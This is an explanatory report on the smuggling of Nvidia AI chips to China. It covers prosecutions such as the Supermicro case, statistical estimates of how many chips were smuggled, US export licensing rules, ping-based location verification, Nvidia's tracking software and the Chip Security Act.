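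Auditors and government inspectors did visit warehouses where the customer claimed to be storing the servers. According to prosecutors, the defendants had filled them with thousands of non-working replicas. Supermicro's auditors came in August 2025. The defendants then put new labels and serial numbers on some of the replicas and reused them for a post-shipment verification by the Commerce Department in December. An inspector who only matched serial numbers against a list could have missed the replicas, but switching on a few servers would have exposed them.

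The Justice Department credits the FBI and BIS with the investigation but does not explain what started it. Epoch AI notes that BIS had put a hold on shipments to the customer long before the indictment, so BIS may already have been suspicious when its officer visited the warehouse. It is unclear whether the dummies fooled anyone in December.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro's chief executive says the three also deceived the company.

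If prosecutors are right, the customer was never going to use the servers, and the declaration was false from the day of the order. The case would then not be one of movement after lawful delivery, even though the servers did reach the declared customer. Toshiba Machine lied about what it was selling, but here the paperwork described the servers accurately and the alleged lie was about who would use them.

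### Chips exported as adapters

In a second case, the exporters did lie about the goods. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a BIS special agent, describes a network that bought Nvidia chips through American intermediaries. The network told sellers that the chips were for customers in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand, where no license was necessary. Workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented company. The export filings called the goods "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers".

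One of the buyers, a company in Houston, bought at least $60 million worth of chips from one American technology firm, partly with money from China. Shipping records show that chips went on to China through Singapore and Malaysia. Fox does not name the company, but its location and dates match those of Hao Global, which pleaded guilty in October 2025 along with its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips for this case, the number that reached China according to the plea deal.

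On May 10, 2025, agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse that were bound for China. Two days later they went there, one of them undercover, and saw people changing the labels. BIS detained the chips. The intended recipients thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million for their release if inspectors could look at them first. At least four of the six inspectors who came worked for a Virginia company owned by a Beijing firm. The Virginia company's president, Benlin Yuan, faces a conspiracy charge. Fox alleges that he also helped to prepare a false account of the customer for BIS.

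This is much the same kind of false declaration as in the Toshiba case, except that Toshiba had to get its fictitious two-axis machine past a licensing office. If an exporter declares a chip as an adapter, nobody applies for a license, and the first official who could notice is a customs officer with a reason to open the box. The logistics company that stored the chips was not well placed to notice either, because its orders typically described the goods by the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets.

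Other prosecutions involve similar methods. In one case, the defendants allegedly planned to send chips from a California supplier to China through Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). In Florida, prosecutors charged four people with conspiring to export Nvidia chips (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). On October 1, 2026, agents arrested the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*).

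### The chips Nvidia could not count

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the clearest suspected case of chips being moved after lawful delivery, though no court has ruled on it. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not see.

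On November 17, 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments took the unusual step of commenting on their open investigation of Megaspeed to "address inaccurate information", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026).

If the chips did leave, Megaspeed's case resembles that of the machines in Nanchang, in that a real buyer bought real goods that ended up in the wrong place. In both cases the seller counted the goods. But McDonnell Douglas had only 19 machines to find, and its license named the only site where they were allowed. Nvidia had to reconcile import records with server racks across several data centers, and a shortfall did not in itself break any license condition.

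### Estimating what nobody saw

The known cases are a poor guide to how many chips have been smuggled into China, because some of the chips in them may never have arrived and some smugglers have surely escaped notice. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, have each built a statistical model to estimate the total, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figures to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three sets of estimates in "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. It counts the newer B200 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents.

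| Estimate | Years | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The often repeated figure of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025 most likely refers to Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 counts H100-equivalents rather than chips, so it is a less likely source even though the number is closer. The range matters more than the median, because smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power at Epoch AI's median and more than half at the top of its range.

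Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. It begins with the chips that left legitimate supply chains, and in simplified form the calculation is:

Total smuggled = (chips in known cases × share that reached China) ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose that 150,000 of them really reached China. The total smuggled would then be 1.5 million if investigators and reporters uncover 10 percent of all smuggling, 600,000 if they uncover 25 percent, and under 190,000 if they uncover 80 percent. Nobody has measured the detection rate, but Epoch AI considers all three rates plausible and puts its median at 25 percent. It based that figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that a smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier shipments.

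Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 percent of the computing power in the known cases. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that many of those chips never arrived, but its estimate still depends heavily on two disputed sets of facts. The estimate also applies one detection rate to schemes of every size. A $2.5 billion scheme is probably easier to find than a suitcase of chips, so a list that already includes the biggest schemes may be missing less than the formula implies.

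The second method, which Epoch AI took largely from CNAS, starts with the market inside China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so vendors advertise, and reporters can count them and ask what they sell. The model multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. The two low figures give a total of fewer than 8,000 chips, and the two high ones give 1.8 million. The model gives these extremes a low probability, but they show how uncertain the inputs are. Epoch AI then adds chips that buyers brought in without a vendor, which it estimates at about 18 percent of the total.

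CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock sellers claimed to have implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, and two sellers may be offering the same chips. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a suitably wide range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips in 2024.

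Epoch AI's two methods for estimating smuggling give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and their ranges overlap a good deal. This is somewhat reassuring because one method counts chips going out and the other counts chips on sale. But the methods are not fully independent, since both rely on some of the same press reports and the same chips may appear in both. Averaging the two estimates gives a narrower range than either has alone, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are unrelated. There is good evidence of smuggling on a scale that matters, but not enough to tell whether it came to 250,000 chips or a million.

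### Who needs a license in December 2026

The rules have changed so often that sellers have had trouble keeping track. The United States restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022. From November 2023, it also required a license for sales to companies anywhere abroad if their headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under American arms embargoes. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement worldwide and absorbed the 2023 provision. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

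Because BIS was not enforcing the new rule, it was unclear whether it still enforced the older requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, which had moved into that rule. BIS confirmed that it did on May 31, 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A chip for a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia therefore needs a license, as BIS says it has since 2023. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get high-end chips in such places in the meantime.

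Until BIS gives further notice, the guidance does not require "bona fide operators" of data centers to stop using chips they already have. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out that the guidance does not define "bona fide operators", so an operator that got its chips during the confusion has some protection but cannot be sure how much.

In November 2026 came the rule on third-party data centers in five more countries. It has an exception for companies with headquarters in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). For chips in the top tier of the control list, the position is now roughly this:

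| Buyer | License |
|---|---|
| In China or Macau | Required. BIS decides case by case on chips below two performance limits, and presumes denial for the rest |
| Elsewhere abroad, with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country | Required, with a presumption of denial |
| In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore or Brazil | Required under the November 2026 rule, except for US-headquartered companies |
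| In another country that needed a license before January 2025 | Still required |
| In any other country | The 2025 rule requires one, but BIS does not enforce it |

One odd result is that BIS considers a Chinese company's application for an H200 for use in Shanghai on its merits, but presumes it will deny an application for the same chip for the company's subsidiary in a third country.

### Conditions on chips for China

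The case-by-case policy dates from January 15, 2026. It covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, a limit more than four times the top-tier threshold, and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The US government takes a 25 percent fee on these sales, according to JD Supra.

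Several of the conditions protect American customers and have little to do with how China uses the chips. An exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American buyers need. Exports of a chip model to China may not exceed half the quantity that American customers have received.

The conditions on use depend mostly on promises. Besides the laboratory test and the list of remote users, BIS requires the exporter to confirm that the chips are not for military, nuclear or missile work and that no barred party will get remote access to them. The exporter also gives BIS the Chinese buyer's description of how it screens its customers and an account of the site's physical security. A buyer that rents out computing power must also agree not to give model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to users the license does not cover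 unless BIS allows it.

BIS has committed to routinely confirming these statements by "any methods it deems appropriate". But the rule itself does not require anyone to inspect the chips after delivery or to report if they are moved. The 1994 McDonnell Douglas licenses, which covered 19 old machines, provided for both. BIS can still add such requirements to individual licenses, and it may have done so for the 879,000 or more chips it had approved by May 2026.

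Legal sales on that scale could take business away from smugglers, since the approvals cover almost twice as many chips as Epoch AI thinks were smuggled in two years. The effect is likely to be smaller than one would expect from those numbers. The Financial Times found in 2025 that the chip most in demand on China's gray market was the B200, which is more powerful than anything the January policy covers. China has also restricted imports of a permitted Nvidia chip before, so an American license does not guarantee a sale.

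BIS does not appear to publish how many of its end-use checks concern AI chips. The inspector general's figures for China and Hong Kong cover all kinds of goods. Even a count of visits for AI chips would be of little use, because one visit to a data center may cover thousands of chips and another may cover a warehouse of replicas. BIS also relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, and companies' reports of their own violations. Feldgoise thinks BIS does find smuggling with these methods but is struggling with AI chips, which is why some members of Congress want the Chip Security Act to require location verification.

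### Nvidia's position

In December 2025, Nvidia called reports of smuggling schemes like the one at Supermicro "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

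The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. That explanation fits the Supermicro case well. Nvidia sold chips to a server maker, the server maker sold servers to a customer, and prosecutors have accused people at the second and third steps. The explanation fits Megaspeed less well, because Epoch AI cites reporting that Nvidia was one of Megaspeed's direct suppliers. Senators also questioned Huang about his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.

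Nvidia does inspect some of its customers' sites. Besides the count at Megaspeed, Epoch AI describes a $120 million order, arranged by a broker for a Chinese appliance company, that was so large that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. The staff wanted to make sure the equipment was working properly, not to check who owned it. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

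The legal question is what Nvidia knew. Fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department on November 17 to investigate whether the company kept selling to customers after seeing evidence that they were diverting chips, or had "deliberately blinded itself". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI advocacy group, organized their letter, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia's board announced a new national security committee the same day.

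At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senator Pete Ricketts called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee is also examining the government's role and has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

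## Verifying where AI chips are

A Japanese machine tool with a relocation detector stops working when someone moves it. AI chips have no such sensor, but a running chip can respond to a signal, and the response time limits how far away the chip can be. Ping-based location verification, or pinging, uses this limit to check where a chip is. Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require pinging for exported AI chips.

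### From reply time to distance

The exchange between a chip and a server has four steps:

1. Before sale, the maker puts a secret number, the private key, inside the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the chip's signature, but only the private key can produce it.
2. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number as a challenge and starts a timer.
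3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.

ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, a paper from a location software vendor that backs the Chip Security Act, describes a scheme of this kind. Each challenge is new, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. As long as the key is still secret, the signature shows that the answer came from the right chip and not from another computer closer to the server.

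The signal has to travel out and back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance a signal could cover in the measured time:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 4 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is within 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km of the server, whatever kind of connection they use. Signals in optical fiber move at about two thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond, so the limit falls to 400 km if the signal spent the whole trip in ordinary fiber.

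Suppose a chip that should be in Singapore is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light, a signal from a server in Singapore would take more than 17 milliseconds to reach the chip and return. If a correctly signed reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sends its request, whatever signed it cannot be in Shenzhen.

A slow reply sets only a loose upper limit on a chip's distance from the server, and it does not prove that the chip is far away. Suppose a chip is in Singapore, 50 km from the server. A signal could make the round trip over a direct fiber in half a millisecond, but the actual cable may take a detour, routers may hold the message in a queue, and the chip needs time to sign the reply. If those delays add 3.5 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 400 km. If a busy network slows the reply to 10 milliseconds the next day, the limit grows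 to 1,000 km, although the chip has not moved. To show that a chip was in Shenzhen, investigators would need a fast reply to a server near Shenzhen.

The operators can reduce this uncertainty by having landmarks ping each other. Since they know the distances between the landmarks, they learn how much delay to expect on each route, though they have to repeat these measurements as the network changes. They can also ping the chip from several landmarks. Each reply places the chip inside a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. Locating chips is harder in some countries because internet providers there route even domestic traffic abroad, which makes a chip look farther away than it is.

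The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a Tech Times report relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fiber covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so to be that accurate, the operators have to account for nearly every other delay on the route. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, gives a more cautious figure of about 50 miles.

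Either figure would usually be enough to identify the country, though not the building. Chips near a border are harder to place. A 4-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out Nanning, a Chinese city about 330 km away, but a 2-millisecond reply would, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light. How well pinging works therefore depends partly on where the landmarks are.

GPS is more precise, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper that proposed the timing method for chips, describes it as easier to fake. According to the paper, a software-only solution is feasible and would probably cost less than $1 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* also describes an update to the chip's firmware, its built-in software, as the main change that pinging would need.

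### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of how well different ways of locating chips would help enforce export controls. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method has to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The study sorted the options into five categories, one of which, geolocation, comes in three types:

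| Category | How it locates a chip | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector goes to the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The chip goes to an inspector | No |
| Video inspection | The inspector sees the chip on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | No |
| Geolocation by GPS | Satellite signals | No |
| Geolocation by network topology | The networks the chip connects to | No |
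| Geolocation by pinging | Reply times to trusted servers | Yes |

All the methods that failed were weak on security, and some were also weak on verifiability or accuracy. For example, a dishonest owner could stage a video inspection or use AI to generate the footage (Avellar 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). CSET recommends that BIS at first accept any method that meets all four criteria, which would currently give companies two options.

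The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling in each what inspections and pinging would cost and how many diverted chips each method would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pinging in any scenario.

Pinging would have an advantage over inspections because, once the landmarks are running, another round of pings costs very little, while each extra inspection costs about as much as the last. If the exported chips were in 200 data centers, checking each one every month would take 2,400 visits a year. In 2023, BIS made 1,509 end-use checks worldwide, covering every kind of product.

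But all 10 million scenarios come from one model with one set of assumptions about how detection works, so they are not independent evidence. Some important quantities are also unknown, including the share of smuggling that is still hidden. Feldgoise adds that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and trouble would deter. Counting chips detected per dollar leaves out deterrence for both methods. It also treats two different kinds of detection alike. An inspector who finds an empty rack has evidence of a violation, while a missing reply to a server is a reason to send an inspector.

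That difference matters because a smuggled chip will most likely stop responding to pings. Its new owner has no reason to let it respond from China and can keep it off the public internet. The operators would then have to tell diverted chips from chips that are unresponsive for other reasons. Suppose that out of a million chips, 2,000 have gone to China and no longer respond, and that in any week 1 percent of the rest miss their pings because of repairs or network faults. The operators would see about 12,000 unresponsive chips, one in six of them diverted. Repeated pings would shorten the list, since faults usually get fixed, while the chips in a diverted shipment stop responding together and don't start again.

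The CSET researchers see inspections as a supplement to pinging, especially for following up leads. Avellar also suggests pinging first, then inspecting by video or on site if the pings show something odd. AI Frontiers argues that pinging is useful as an early warning even if it is imperfect. It cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If pinging had shown that the first few hundred chips never came online in India, BIS might have stopped the rest.

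### Before a chip is switched on

Pinging can locate only a chip that has power and a connection. Avellar points out that it gives little information during shipping and warehousing, when many of the known diversions took place. Neither the dummy servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case nor real servers still in their boxes could have answered a ping, so a missing reply would not by itself distinguish the two.

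A deadline for bringing chips online at the declared site would help. If the limit were 60 days, for example, the customer in the Supermicro case would have had to explain by then why its chips were not online there. Prosecutors say the scheme ran for about two years. The deadline would have to allow for data centers that open late, as the Chinese machining center for McDonnell Douglas's machine tools did. A dishonest buyer could claim such a delay, but an inspector could check by visiting the site.

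The method also depends on the key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical possession of a chip may be able to extract its key, and then another device could answer for it. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. In small tests, their method recognized the same chip with up to 100 percent accuracy. This is promising, but a working system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners might not want it to succeed, and do so in changing conditions.

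Nobody appears to have published a field trial in which people tried to get chips past the system. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, which suggests that existing chips can take part in the exchange. The demonstration is weaker evidence of how well the method would work across an entire country's networks, or against a smuggler with money and time.

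### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's own software is the nearest thing to a large test. In December 2025 the company announced an optional tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could install to monitor their chips. It records the chips' condition and how long messages take to travel between the customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. From those times it can estimate a chip's location about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. Nvidia told Wccftech that the technology helps indicate which country a chip is in.

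On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, and customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their products during BIS audits. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chip models, or said what happens to a customer that refuses.

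The rule is aimed at customers like Megaspeed. If each of Megaspeed's chips had been reporting its location, Nvidia could have seen the shortfall of about 50,000 as it grew. But the tool covers only a little over 100,000 chips worldwide, fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone imported. The requirement also does not cover the buyers in some other cases, such as the Houston company that bought its chips inside the United States.

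The tool may also leave out many chips already abroad. It relies on attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself. Nvidia says this works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Tech Times reports. The H200, which BIS may license for China, belongs to the generation before Blackwell. The H100 does too, but others have demonstrated location verification on it, so the limit seems to come from Nvidia's product rather than from the method.

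Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip is in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Tech Times added that adversaries with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

### Sensing a move, reporting it and stopping the product

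Fleet Intelligence and pinging both alert someone other than the owner that a product may have moved, which relocation detectors do badly. Neither can stop the product from working.

| | Relocation detector | Pinging | Fleet Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Movement of the machine | Reply time to trusted servers | The chip's signed reports and message times |
| How small a move it can notice | On some machines, a move across the shop floor | About 20 miles at best | Roughly a change of country |
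| Who gets the information | The maker, once the owner asks for an unlock code | Whoever runs the servers | The customer and Nvidia, and BIS in an audit |
| Without a network connection | Still works | No reply | No report |
| What happens to the product | It locks | Nothing | Nothing |

A relocation detector locks a machine that has been moved, and the owner has to get the maker to unlock it. With pinging, the authorities have to act, and a smuggled chip keeps computing while they notice that it has stopped responding, rule out a fault and arrange a visit, possibly in a country that has to give permission first. Officials needed 500 days to get McDonnell Douglas's last machine to an approved site, even though they knew exactly where it was. In that time, a cluster of smuggled chips could complete several long training runs.

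One design comes closer to a relocation detector. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida, a co-founder of the chip security company Caspia Technologies, describes systems that ping their neighbors and can detect when they have been moved away from them. He says a smuggler would have to move essentially the whole group to avoid detection. That would be a real obstacle to taking a few servers out of a working data center, but it would have done little in the Supermicro case, where the servers allegedly left for China before anyone had installed them near other systems.

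### Should a chip be able to switch itself off?

Pinging doesn't stop a smuggled chip from working, so some proposals go further. The IAPS paper mentions remote lockdown, or slowing a chip down, as a possible later step. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a "High Security" certification for chips that can detect when they are in a forbidden location or put to a forbidden use, and can enforce the export rules themselves. BIS would allow larger exports of certified chips, so chipmakers and their customers would benefit from accepting the restriction.

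Such a restriction can work in two ways. In the first, the maker sends the chip a command to stop. An honest customer would notice nothing until then, but the command can't reach a chip kept off the internet, as a careful smuggler would keep it. In the second, the chip works for a fixed period and then needs a new code. Haas used codes like this, which worked without a network connection, to make customers in Russia keep up their payments. A smuggled chip would stop when its code expired, but so would a lawful customer's chip if the code server failed or the maker went out of business.

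Nvidia rejects any remote shutdown. It says its own software only monitors chips and cannot serve as a backdoor or a kill switch. 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia therefore could not turn off its chips even if it learned that some were in China. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as the same problem, because both could make foreign customers distrust its chips and buy elsewhere. The Chinese government also opposes location verification.

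The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even a location feature would make chips less secure, and could make the systems that use them less secure too. Supporters reply that a location check does not give anyone access to a customer's data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund contrasts a location check with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a backdoor that let law enforcement read messages.

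The security objection is much stronger against shutdown than against location checks. Any added firmware may contain a flaw, but a chip that signs a random number reveals little, while someone who stole the ability to stop chips could halt data centers in many countries at once. Mistakes would also do more harm. In the earlier example, about 10,000 honestly held chips missed their pings in a week. A phone call about each would be a nuisance, but an automatic shutdown would stop them all, some possibly in the middle of a training run.

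A shutdown is still the only one of these measures that would take computing power away from a smuggler without anyone having to find the chip. A less drastic version could slow an unresponsive chip after several months and several warnings. The delay would leave time to fix accidental faults, but it would also give a smuggler several months of full use.

Congress has not proposed requiring any of this so far. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act stated that it should not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a device outside a permitted area.

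### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the act in May 2025. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who later cosponsored it, had been preparing his own bill, which would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. As introduced, the act would have required a "chip security mechanism" for the advanced chips in entry 3A090 of the control list and for the products in the related entry 4A090. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

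Despite the talk of tracking, a chip security mechanism need not be anything inside the chip. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four possibilities:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certification by an American company or its subsidiary that it can account for all the chips, if it keeps continuous and secure control of them;
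- pinging from a trusted landmark server;
- other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

The second option would suit a large American cloud company that runs its own data centers abroad, but Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, could not have used it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a supporter without legal training, quotes the main passages and compares them with the original. Nearly every deadline had become longer:

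| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a mechanism for exported chips | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce requires reports of failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | It "shall" | It "may", within two years of the assessment |

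Rehman assumes that pressure from industry explains the delays, which is plausible but unproven. These are upper limits, so the department could move faster.

The reporting duty is broader in the March text than in CSIS's summary of the original. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism "fails to confirm" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. This wording suits pinging well. A smuggled chip will probably never send a response showing that it is in China, so a rule that required credible evidence of diversion could miss it. Under the March text, the company would have to report a chip that kept failing to respond. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had defended the 2025 version by saying that companies would keep the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence, so the newer text would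 give the government more information.

Rehman mainly objects that the audits are "periodic" and need not be random or at short notice, so a buyer could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case make this a serious objection. UN inspectors in Iraq made most of their visits without notice to keep sites from preparing. Commerce could require surprise audits under the act, but in many countries it would still need the host government's agreement.

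Commerce also decides which mechanism counts, and it could accept one that CSET considers too weak. Company certification resembles the inventory tools that failed CSET's security test, unless the Secretary defines "secure control" strictly. Another clause allows but does not require the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without that record, officials would have no complete list to check the pings against.

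### Whether makers can do it

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It and other industry groups had already written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about "burdensome" requirements and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any law was passed. Tech Policy Press argued that tracking chips in real time is not feasible at scale, because they sit inside servers within several layers of other equipment.

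Foster gave a different account to MIT Technology Review in November, saying Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. Their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about it, so Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, is the only source for the claim.

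Nvidia's later conduct supports him. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company made location software a condition for some of its customers, which it would be unlikely to do if the software did not work. The argument about real-time tracking also does not apply to what the bill requires. A server can challenge a chip once a day or once a week, and the equipment around the chip does not matter if the message gets through. The March text requires only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law, so a method that turned out to be infeasible would not be compulsory.

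The industry's stronger argument is that the requirements are untested. Pinging has no public track record against determined opponents, and the first smugglers to face it will look for weaknesses that no simulation included. A trial before the deadline could reveal some of these weaknesses. For example, Commerce could move a few hundred chips between data centers without telling the landmark operators, then count how many moves the operators detected and how many false alarms they raised.

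### Into the defense bill

The act's supporters have tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered chip security language as an amendment to the House version. The amendment would have Commerce look for mechanisms that show whether someone has "illegally diverted or accessed" a chip, so the search would cover who uses chips as well as where they are. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the act would be in a package of changes to the Senate version, along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

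Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. He gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called it his first signal of support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so negotiators seem to have kept the choice of mechanisms.

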